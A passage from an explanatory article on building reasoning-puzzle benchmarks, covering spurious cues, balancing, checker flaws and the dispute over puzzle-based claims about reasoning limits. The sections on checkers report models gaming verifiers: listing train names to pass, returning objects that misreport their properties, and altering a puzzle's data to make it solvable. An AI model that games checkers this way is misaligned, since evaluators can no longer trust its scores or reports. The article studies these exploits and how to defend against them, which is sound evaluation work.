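The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned them should have done well throughout. Training on a mixture of both samplers didn't solve the problem. The model was again nearly perfect on the mixture, but its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when the researchers adjusted the answers-first sampler to allow more alternative proofs.

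One of the cues was the number of rules. In the rules-first set, the statement follows in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern doesn't come from a programming mistake, because an extra rule can make a new statement provable but never makes a provable one unprovable. The answer therefore tends to be "yes" more often in puzzles with more rules, whichever sampler produces them. The strength of the relationship depends on the sampler, which explains why a model that relies on it fails when the sampler changes.

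To confirm that BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues selected a balanced set of puzzles in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The accuracy of the model trained on the original rules-first set then dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on six-step puzzles. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original set.

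BERT is small and old, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a current model learns. But the cues are in the puzzles, so any model trained on a generator's output can learn them. The experiment also suggests a useful audit, writing a second sampler that can produce the same puzzles by a different method and comparing the scores. The puzzles compared should match in size and number of steps, because otherwise the second sampler's puzzles may simply be harder.

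### Why removing cues one at a time is not enough

Removing a cue means discarding puzzles until it no longer predicts the answer. If a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "yes", the designer can keep all the "no" puzzles and an equal number of the others, which is 2(1 − *p*) of the total. The generator therefore has to produce 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as many puzzles as the designer needs. This grows quickly when cues act together, as Zhang and colleagues found in their rules-first set:

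| Puzzles with | Share with the answer "yes" | Puzzles needed for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These are minimum figures for one combination of values, and other combinations may be worse. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, took 5.6 million puzzles and 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Extending the range to 110 would have taken more than ten times as long.

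Balancing each cue separately takes less work, but combinations of cues can still give away the answer. In the odd-and-even example above, half the puzzles with an odd target may be solvable, and so may half of those with an odd total. Neither feature alone then predicts whether a puzzle is solvable, but the two together always do. Nobody can list every such combination in advance.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too much balancing discards meaningful information, although too little leaves false cues in the data. In reasoning puzzles, more rules make more statements provable, so a set balanced to remove that relationship is an unusual selection of puzzles.

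Brown and colleagues had some success with removal when they deleted 54% of VSI-Bench, using filters written for each type of question. A trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the remaining set tests a different mixture of skills.

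Asking for a solution instead of a yes or no avoids much of the problem, since a solver that infers from a cue that a subset probably exists must still find which numbers are in it. For yes-or-no puzzles, matched pairs that differ in one decisive detail work better than a long list of corrections.

### Twelve easy problems and their NP-complete twins

P2NPCBench (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*) applies this idea to whole problems instead of single instances. It pairs each of twelve NP-complete problems with a similar problem that has a fast algorithm. The model has to write a Python program that solves the problem, so it has to identify whether the problem has a fast algorithm. In graph colouring, for example, neighbouring points must have different colours. With two colours, choosing a colour for one point forces the colours of its neighbours,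 then of their neighbours, until the program finishes or finds a clash. With three, each neighbour still has two options, so the program has to search.

The table shows the detail that separates the twins and the average share of statements that twelve models solved.

| Problem | NP-complete version | Solved | Easy twin | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring points | three colours | 40.0% | two colours | 74.7% |
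| Satisfying clauses | up to three literals each | 45.5% | two literals each | 70.8% |
| Matching | triples | 64.4% | pairs | 69.6% |
| Finding points that are all linked, or all unlinked | any network | 51.3% | networks of overlapping intervals | 84.3% |
| Cheapest connecting network | links chosen points | 32.8% | links every point | 68.3% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | each job has its own route | 28.6% | two machines, same route | 73.6% |
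| Covering items exactly once | sets of three | 21.0% | sets of two | 62.2% |
| Placing linked points in a row | any network | 20.1% | networks without loops | 45.5% |
| Shipping whole units through a network | several goods | 33.7% | one kind of goods | 54.3% |
| Colouring links | three links at every point | 24.2% | points in two groups, links only between them | 26.7% |
| Cutting a network apart | three or more terminals | 25.9% | two terminals | 56.9% |
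| Scheduling with required order | several machines | 36.8% | one machine | 78.6% |
| **Average** | | **35.4%** | | **63.8%** |

A model might recognise a textbook problem from its wording, so the project disguised the statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one, for example as a practical task in an unfamiliar setting, and a fixed panel of four other models tried to solve it. A further model looked for the shortcut that the successful panel members had in common, and Gemini rewrote the statement to remove it. This continued until the whole panel failed or ten rounds had passed. The result was 2,114 statements averaging 378 words, 1,003 of them NP-complete.

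Rewriting a problem until models fail is risky because they also fail when the rewrite changes the question. Each rewrite therefore had to pass several checks. An existing solution program had to reproduce the output of every example in the new text. Automatic checks confirmed that the input format and numerical limits were unchanged and that no algorithm or complexity class was named. A model outside the panel had to solve the rewrite and pass the basic tests, and another had to give it full marks for matching the original question exactly.

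Three annotators compared 480 of the rewrites with the originals, and Sayeedi and colleagues removed the 20 (4.2%) that changed the task or introduced an error. If the same rate holds for the unchecked rewrites, about 70 unfaithful ones remain. That error rate is tolerable when the difference between the twins is 28 percentage points, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

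Every model did worse on the NP-complete statements than on their twins. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% of the NP-complete statements and 94.4% of the twins, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 21.2% and 75.5%. Kimi K3, which took no part in the rewriting and isn't among the twelve, solved 37% and 87%.

This gap alone doesn't show that models fail to recognise the boundary. NP-complete problems usually need more complicated programs, and a model can recognise such a problem but still write a faulty program. An estimated 44.1% of the failed test cases on the NP-complete side were crashes, and malformed or truncated code caused nearly half of the crashes in a sample. Raising the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds increased the share solved only from 28.5% to 31.9%.

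The effect of rewording is better evidence about whether models recognize a problem, because the required program stays the same. Between the original statements and the final rewrites, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easy twins and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete versions. Models that solve the textbook version of a problem often fail when the same problem is reworded. But the loop kept whatever wording made its panel of models fail, and some of the twelve models tested are closely related to panel members, so the drop partly reflects that selection. Rewrites produced without testing them on models would probably lower accuracy less.

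Some of the NP-complete tests may also be easier than they look. Sayeedi and colleagues say that search cannot feasibly solve their large three-colouring instances, which have planted solutions and up to about 1,200 points. But according to the analysis by Krzakala and Zdeborová discussed earlier, planted three-colourings are easy to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test for 52.4% of the three-colouring statements.

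### Familiar games with unfamiliar rules

Changing a familiar game is another way to test whether a score depends on recognition. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) altered ten puzzle games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi, to make 5,250 puzzles. Some are larger or have more entangled clues. Others have a different form, such as a Sudoku with letters instead of digits or with irregular regions, or an added rule, such as no repeats on the diagonals. All 21 models did worse on the altered puzzles than on 1,389 puzzles in the usual forms.

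Much of that drop comes from ordinary difficulty. To separate the causes, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of change lowered the open models' average accuracy. In Sudoku, enlarging the search lowered it by about 39 percentage points, an unfamiliar form by 23 and a new rule by 14. In Binario, a game of filling a grid with two symbols, enlarging the search lowered it by 74 points.

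Minesweeper provides the clearest evidence of reliance on familiar rules. In the usual game, a number tells the player how many neighbouring squares contain mines. In the altered version, it gives the number of neighbouring *clusters* of mines. The altered puzzles include more clues, and a conventional solver needs fewer decisions to solve them, yet the change cost the models about 30 points. The new rule may simply be harder for a model to apply, since it has to keep track of which mines touch, so the loss isn't all due to habit. (A designer can also alter a famous puzzle so that it becomes trivial and see whether a model still gives the famous solution.)

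### Testing a checker with wrong answers

Even a set without cues can give inflated scores if its checker accepts wrong answers. A checker's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. Designers usually test a checker with correct answers, which can reveal only false negatives.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends *fuzzing*, or feeding the checker many deliberately flawed answers before any model sees it. For subset-sum, these would include a number that isn't on the list, a number used twice, a sum that is off by one, an empty answer, and two contradictory answers in one reply. The tests should also include correct answers in an unusual order or format. Submitting a nonsense word would have exposed the fault in Reasoning Gym's Game of Life task, where any text earned full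 credit.

Ray planted bugs in several checkers. One accepted the first number it found anywhere in a reply, and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced that to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. A solver can find such bugs without reading the checker's code. A program that tried answer templates and saw only whether each earned credit found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on the mathematics checker.

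Those rates don't measure how common such bugs are in practice, because Ray added the bugs deliberately. A test of existing software is more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so a more lenient designer might have accepted them too. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 replies, compared with 90 for math-verify. The program jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An auditor should therefore record how many answers a checker could read as well as how many it accepted.

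A checker without bugs can still test too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied one such checker in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. In their puzzles, a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the submitted rule sorted the given trains correctly, so some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

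The researchers exposed these answers by checking each one again on a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails. The models found to give such answers, including GPT-5, had been trained with automatic checkers. GPT-5-mini gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues also trained a model twice, changing only the checker. It learned to list names increasingly often when its answers were checked on the original puzzles, but not when they were checked on the renamed ones.

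### Solvers that exploit the checker

When a solver answers with a program, it may be able to interfere with the checker. An evaluation measured how often this happens with about 80 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 250 hard Python puzzles from ACES, a method that uses language models to write puzzles covering many combinations of programming skills. Each puzzle is a checking function, and the model has to write a program whose output the function accepts. The evaluators collected ten answers per puzzle from each model.

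The checking function ran in the same Python session as the model's program. Some models exploited this by returning objects that misreported their properties or by altering the functions and data the checker relied on. One model found that a puzzle was impossible, changed its data to make it solvable, and solved the new version.

In every model family the evaluators compared, the reasoning version exploited the checker more often than its ordinary counterpart, by a factor of between 2.0 and 22.8, with a median of about 3.5. The largest factors occurred where the ordinary model had very few exploits. Microsoft's Phi-4 produced 5 in 2,500 answers, and its two reasoning versions produced 102 and 114, each still less than 5% of the version's answers. Most models rarely exploited the checker, and nearly all the cases came from 10 to 15 models.

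The exploits were frequent enough to distort the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at first seemed far ahead of comparable models, but more than 10% of its apparent solutions were exploits, and removing them erased most of its lead over older models. The evaluators found the exploits with a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. The program made no mistakes on 96 hand-labelled examples, but the evaluators had refined it on such examples, so it may miss new kinds of exploit.

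A few of the puzzles had faulty checkers that no honest answer could satisfy. The evaluators report that no model response identified a puzzle as having no solution. However, the models were instructed to respond "only in code", which left no obvious way to do so.

### Making a checker harder to fool

The simplest protection is to accept only plain data, such as whole numbers in a fixed format. A subset-sum answer can be a list of positions, which the checker uses to look up the numbers in its own copy of the puzzle. The checker never runs code the solver wrote, so the solver can't fake the answer's length or value. Liang and colleagues also require answers in a fixed format, which prevents a checker from rejecting a correct solution because of its layout.

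If the puzzle has to allow programs, the solver's program should run in isolation from the checker. The evaluator saves the program's output as plain text, closes the session, and passes the text to a checker that works from its own copy of the puzzle. A solver that changes the puzzle's data then changes only its own copy. Isolation doesn't help with a checker that tests too little, because a solver can list the trains by name without interfering with anything.

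Independently written checkers protect against the designer's mistakes. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), language models write new kinds of puzzle together with their generators and checkers. Several separately written programs solve each instance from its underlying data, and a majority vote sets the correct answer. If there is no majority, the puzzle goes back for revision. Other models then try to solve the puzzle with code, given only its text. The puzzle passes if at least three of five get the majority's answer.

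The last step, a review based on the text, can catch puzzles whose text describes a different puzzle or leaves out a rule. Comparing solver programs can't reveal this fault, because programs that work from the underlying data can still agree perfectly. In a sample of 100 attempts to create a new kind of puzzle, the programs agreed in 93, but only 55 passed the review. Some of the rejected puzzles may have been sound but too hard for the reviewers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected puzzles tend to be harder. The process cost $1.18 per accepted kind of puzzle, mostly for the checks.

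A majority vote is more reliable when the programs' errors are independent. If each of three programs is wrong on 5% of instances and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on at most about 0.7%. If one language model writes all three and misreads a rule the same way each time, the programs will agree on the wrong answer. Using different models, or different algorithms such as dynamic programming and meet-in-the-middle, makes shared mistakes less likely.

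Unsolvable control puzzles can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. The designer proves by exhaustive search that a few puzzles have no solution and mixes them in with the rest. If a proposed solution to one of these puzzles earns credit, the checker has made an error or been exploited. If none of 100 proposed solutions to the controls earns credit, the designer can be 95% confident that the checker wrongly accepts less than about 3% of solutions proposed for puzzles of this kind. This rate is likely to be higher on the controls than on the whole set, because a solver may try to exploit the checker only when it can't find a valid solution.

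The instructions should let the solver answer that no solution exists, but a solver can give that answer correctly without a valid reason. HardcoreLogic includes 1,350 unsolvable puzzles, and Liang and colleagues examined a sample of the replies that correctly identified them. Stronger models usually gave a valid reason. The weakest model in the study, MiniMax-M1, more often called a puzzle unsolvable because it had failed to find a solution. Such a model would give the same answer to a solvable puzzle that was too hard for it, so the unsolvable controls should closely resemble the solvable puzzles, and the evaluator should count how often a model wrongly calls a solvable puzzle unsolvable.

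## Setting the difficulty and knowing what it measures

Even when the puzzles and the checker are sound, a designer can misread a falling score. Most generators have a size setting, and raising it usually lowers scores. But a larger puzzle can require searching more possibilities, writing a longer answer, reading more text or doing harder arithmetic at each step, and a solver that fails may be weak at only one of these.

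### More numbers or longer numbers

A subset-sum generator has two size settings, the count of numbers and the range it draws them from. Suppose it starts with 20 numbers up to 2^20, which gives the solver about 120 digits to read. Doubling the count raises this to about 240 digits, and so does doubling the length of the numbers by raising the limit to 2^40 (about a trillion). The two changes otherwise have little in common.

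| Setting | Digits to read | Possible subsets | Average random guesses to hit the target | Numbers in a typical answer | Digits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 numbers up to 2^20 | 120 | 1 million | 0.9 million | 10 | 6 |
| 40 numbers up to 2^20 | 240 | 1 trillion | 5 million | 20 | 6 |
| 20 numbers up to 2^40 | 240 | 1 million | 1 million | 10 | 12 |
| 40 numbers up to 2^40 | 480 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 | 12 |

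Doubling the count alone makes a random search only about five times longer, because some 230,000 subsets then sum to the target. It mainly adds reading and makes the answer longer. Doubling the length alone hardly changes the search but makes every addition twice as long. The search grows sharply only when both settings rise together, which keeps the density near 1. The reading, copying and adding also grow, so a low score on the last row could come from trouble with any of these or with the search.

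As a control to separate arithmetic errors from search errors, the evaluator can name the subset and ask only for its sum. If a model can't reliably add twenty 12-digit numbers, its failure on the full puzzle is no evidence about its ability to search.

Errors in arithmetic grow with length. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked three models from 2025 to multiply 7,869 by other numbers, and accuracy fell as those numbers got longer. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

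### The Tower of Hanoi as a test of endurance

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2^*n* − 1 moves, and ten need 1,023.

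The Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any search. The solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Adding disks only makes the answer longer.

Suppose a solver makes the right move 99.9% of the time, each move is independent of the others, and one mistake spoils the attempt. It then finishes ten disks with probability 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. At 99.99% per move, it finishes about 90% of the time.

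| Disks | Moves | Finishes at 99.9% per move | Finishes at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

On a graph, the 99.9% column would look like a collapse between eight and twelve disks, although the solver is equally good at every move.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A solver with accuracy *p* per step can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, that is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement in accuracy too small to notice on a one-step test.

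To measure endurance on a task that needs no planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A solver does much the same when it checks a subset-sum answer. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But among those that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time.

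Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. This was partly because earlier mistakes led to later ones. When the researchers put wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, it made more errors afterward. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect. As of September 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

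Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose instead that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate *r* and a count of the ways to go wrong. If that count is two, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. A solver that follows this curve and succeeds half the time at some length would succeed 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at double. With a constant error rate, the figures would be 71% and 25%. The formula therefore gives a high plateau and then a steep fall.

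They tested it on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with randomly relabelled disks. They gave the solver a rule for which disk to move at each step and asked for the first *c* moves. Accuracy still fell steeply, close to the predicted curve. This shows that a steep fall can occur when the solver has no strategy left to discover. The good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

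### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported such a fall and drew a stronger conclusion from it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap ends on a narrow board, in at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves;
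- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked each move. Ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

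Two other findings seemed to point to a more serious problem than accuracy declining over long solutions. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle also hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face fundamental barriers.

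The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the experiments had measured limits on output. The Apple team had capped most models at 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models broke off a long list of moves with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

In the first draft, Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the growing list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the token limit at about seven disks, just where the models failed. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the estimate to about ten tokens per move, with each move written once. At that rate 12 disks would fit, so the limit can't explain failures at eight. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop early.

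More damagingly, Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had tested such puzzles and counted every failure against the models. Lawsen also pointed out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi needs almost no thought per move, whereas finding the *shortest* solution in Blocks World is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The Apple team told the models to find the shortest Blocks World solution, even though its checker accepted any valid one.

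In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion and defended it on several grounds:

- **Output limits.** With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100, long before the model ran out of space.
- **Random choice of words.** Models normally pick each token partly at random. Turning this off for DeepSeek-R1 didn't prevent the collapse. With eight disks it solved 18.2% of puzzles with the randomness on and almost none with it off.
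- **River Crossing.** Most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.
- **Familiarity.** Supplying a procedure didn't help in Checker Jumping either, so the result wasn't peculiar to a famous puzzle.

The early mistakes are good evidence against a hard output limit, but they don't rule out poor endurance, because a solver that tends to make a mistake after 100 moves will do so whether the puzzle needs 255 moves or 1,023. Turning off the randomness doesn't rule it out either, since the most probable token can still be wrong. The procedure supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search.

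Solution length is a weaker explanation for the failures on River Crossing, because a model that can make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi fails there after four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the models failed because the rules were unfamiliar, and the size setting doesn't control how familiar the rules are.

### Later tests of the same puzzles

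Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward, so they concluded that output length was not the main cause. However, errors could still accumulate, because the model had to make every move correctly across the whole series of requests.

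The River Crossing results changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. The model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles are easy despite their size, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and after 98 such round trips the last two pairs can cross together. The hardest puzzles were in the middle, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work and there is no simple pattern to follow. The model also handled three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of the Apple team's models had failed.

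If accumulated errors cause the collapse, correcting them at each step should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle this way with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gives each move to a model as a separate task, discards replies that look unreliable, and keeps collecting answers until one leads by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is independent and right 99% of the time, and all the wrong votes agree. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. The result shows what the whole system can do, including how it divides up the task, rather than how well a single model reasons.

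The most detailed figures come from *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, July 2026), which tested six models and used a panel of language models to identify failures in which a tested model gave up and wrote that the answer would be too long.

| Model | 5 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 20% |
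| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 5% |

Accuracy falls steadily here rather than dropping suddenly at eight disks. The last column partly supports Lawsen, since most failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, which the Apple team had tested, came from giving up. The other models mostly attempted the puzzle and made mistakes. These shares are rough, because the panel wrongly flagged about a fifth of the replies that human readers had cleared and missed about a fifth of those the readers had flagged.

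If o4-mini made errors at a constant rate, its 61% success rate at eight disks would fall to 14% at ten and less than 0.1% at twelve. Its actual success rates were 22% and 4%, which suggests that some of its attempts were much more reliable than others.

For the Claude models, the output limit becomes a problem again at twelve disks. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that these models use 25 tokens per move, so the answer would take about 102,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Failures at that size therefore aren't evidence about reasoning. All six models date from 2025, so the table doesn't describe the best models of late 2026.

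### What predicts the difficulty of pencil puzzles

Puzzles that need real deduction give a better idea of how much the number of moves matters. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, March 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles that are solved by filling in, shading or drawing on a grid. The puzzles were of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, and each kind had five short, five medium and five long puzzles, measured by the number of moves required. Every puzzle had exactly one solution.

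The number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, and the kind of puzzle explained 24%. The best single predictor, which explained 38.5%, was how much a standard compression program, zlib, could shrink the list of moves in the solution. Compression programs replace repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a solution that repeats a pattern shrinks more than one in which every move is different.

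Waugh's explanation is that models can continue a repetitive solution once they have found part of it, while an irregular one requires a new decision at each step. River Crossing with a boat for four fits this idea. But Waugh defines the ratio as compressed size divided by original size, which makes it low for repetitive solutions, and then describes those solutions as having a high ratio. The percentages don't show which is right, because they measure the strength of the relationship and not its direction. Short texts also tend to compress badly, so the ratio partly reflects length. The finding is good evidence that counting moves is a poor way to set difficulty, but only weak evidence that repetition makes a puzzle easy.

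The length of a solution still matters even when the solution is compressible. The list of moves for ten disks is extremely regular, yet the models from 2025 failed to write it out. Half the puzzles in Waugh's set needed 54 moves or fewer, so endurance was less likely to affect the results.

The scores also depended on how long a model could run. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning, solved 27.3% of the puzzles in a single reply, and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 27.0%. But 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed before returning an answer, apparently because the server cut them off after a few hours. GPT-5.2 solved about 42% of the puzzles for which it returned an answer. Waugh ran each test only once, so small differences between models mean little.

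### Letting the solver check moves or run code

In a second version of the test, models could make moves, check which rules the board currently broke, and start again. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways, its score rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning rose from almost zero to 30% on a smaller set. With feedback, one mistake no longer ruins an attempt, so success on a longer puzzle depends less on sustained accuracy and more on finding and fixing errors.

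Letting solvers run code changes even more. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, a puzzle of 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen made too few attempts for precise figures. For a solver that answers with a program, 15 disks are no harder than five. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows only that the models could recall or write it, not that they could carry out the moves.

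Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for that reason, comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could do it instantly. Excluding tools is reasonable for testing step-by-step execution, but it is less reasonable to treat the result as a limit on problem-solving in general, since a person who had to make 1,023 moves would also want to use a program.

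Running code saves a solver from carrying out the steps itself, but only if it can work out what to compute. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, with and without code, on predicting the next step in a chain of reasoning. Without code, accuracy fell sharply as the chain grew longer. When the models could run code up to ten times per question, the two trained to reason at length no longer collapsed at any length tested. The other two became more accurate, but their accuracy still fell as the chain grew longer.

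*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a 2025 analysis of models that can call a code interpreter, found that they used it for search, listing possibilities and dynamic programming as well as arithmetic. Those tasks make up nearly all the work of solving a subset-sum puzzle. A program adds 12-digit numbers as reliably as 6-digit ones, so longer numbers make the puzzle harder only if they make the program's algorithm impractical. In a puzzle with 20 numbers, increasing their size from 2^20 to 2^40 makes dynamic programming impractical, at about 110 trillion steps, but hardly slows a program that tries every subset.

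A higher count matters only once meet-in-the-middle runs out of memory. At 60 numbers, it must store about 2 billion sums, which take up 17 gigabytes, more memory than many laptops have. A drop in the score at that point would suggest that the solver lacks Schroeppel and Shamir's memory-saving refinement. For a solver without tools, the same drop at 20 numbers would more likely come from bookkeeping errors.

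### Reporting a curve instead of one score

A single average hides all this, because it depends on which sizes the designer included. In the tests by Igbinedion and colleagues, o4-mini averaged 74% over nine sizes and DeepSeek R1 averaged 64%. On two to five disks alone, both would have averaged about 99%. On eight, ten and twelve disks, o4-mini would have averaged 29% and DeepSeek R1 11%. An evaluator should report the accuracy at each size and the size at which it falls below 50%. Labels such as "easy" and "hard" can't replace these figures, especially if the designer based the labels on the scores of particular models.

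The curve is easier to interpret if only one component changes along it. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) generates questions about relationships, such as who is older than whom, with separate settings for the underlying problem and its presentation. One setting adds people or objects, while others add irrelevant story text or scramble the order of the facts. An evaluator can therefore lengthen the text without making the deduction harder. For subset-sum, one curve could vary how many numbers there are while keeping their range fixed, and another could vary the range while keeping the count fixed. The addition-only control could be plotted beside each curve.

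The choice of axis also affects how sudden a decline looks. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the moves, so accuracy seems to fall much more suddenly when plotted against disks than against moves. Shojaee and colleagues plotted both. Their graph against moves shows that models could be right more than half the time on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves and still fail on River Crossing puzzles of about ten, so a curve for one kind of puzzle doesn't predict performance on another.

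Each point needs enough attempts. With 25 attempts, as in the Apple experiments, a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and no successes is still compatible with a true rate of about 11%. With 200, the standard error falls to 3.5 percentage points. The attempts can be on different puzzles. Liu, Prior and their colleagues generated 30 sets of 200 questions at each of eight settings and found that sets made with the same settings gave similar scores.

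It also helps to record where and how each attempt failed. *LEAD* (2026) describes tests on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping that give the solver the best strategy and require both the move and the resulting position at every step. If the move is wrong, the solver has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the position is wrong, the solver has failed to track the state of the puzzle. Refusals, server failures and answers cut off by a token limit belong in separate counts, as do results with and without tools.

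Finally, the sizes should be close enough together to reveal a peak in difficulty in the middle. River Crossing was easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro with three pairs and a boat for two, and with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A test that used only those two versions would have missed the five-pair puzzle, which was the hardest for it.

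## Must the puzzles get harder as solvers improve?

A test reaches *saturation* when the leading solvers all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. If a program generates the puzzles, the designer can respond by raising its difficulty setting, and some researchers argue that a good benchmark must always allow this. Others reply that a fixed set of puzzles stays useful long after the best solvers have mastered it.

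### How much one puzzle reveals about a solver

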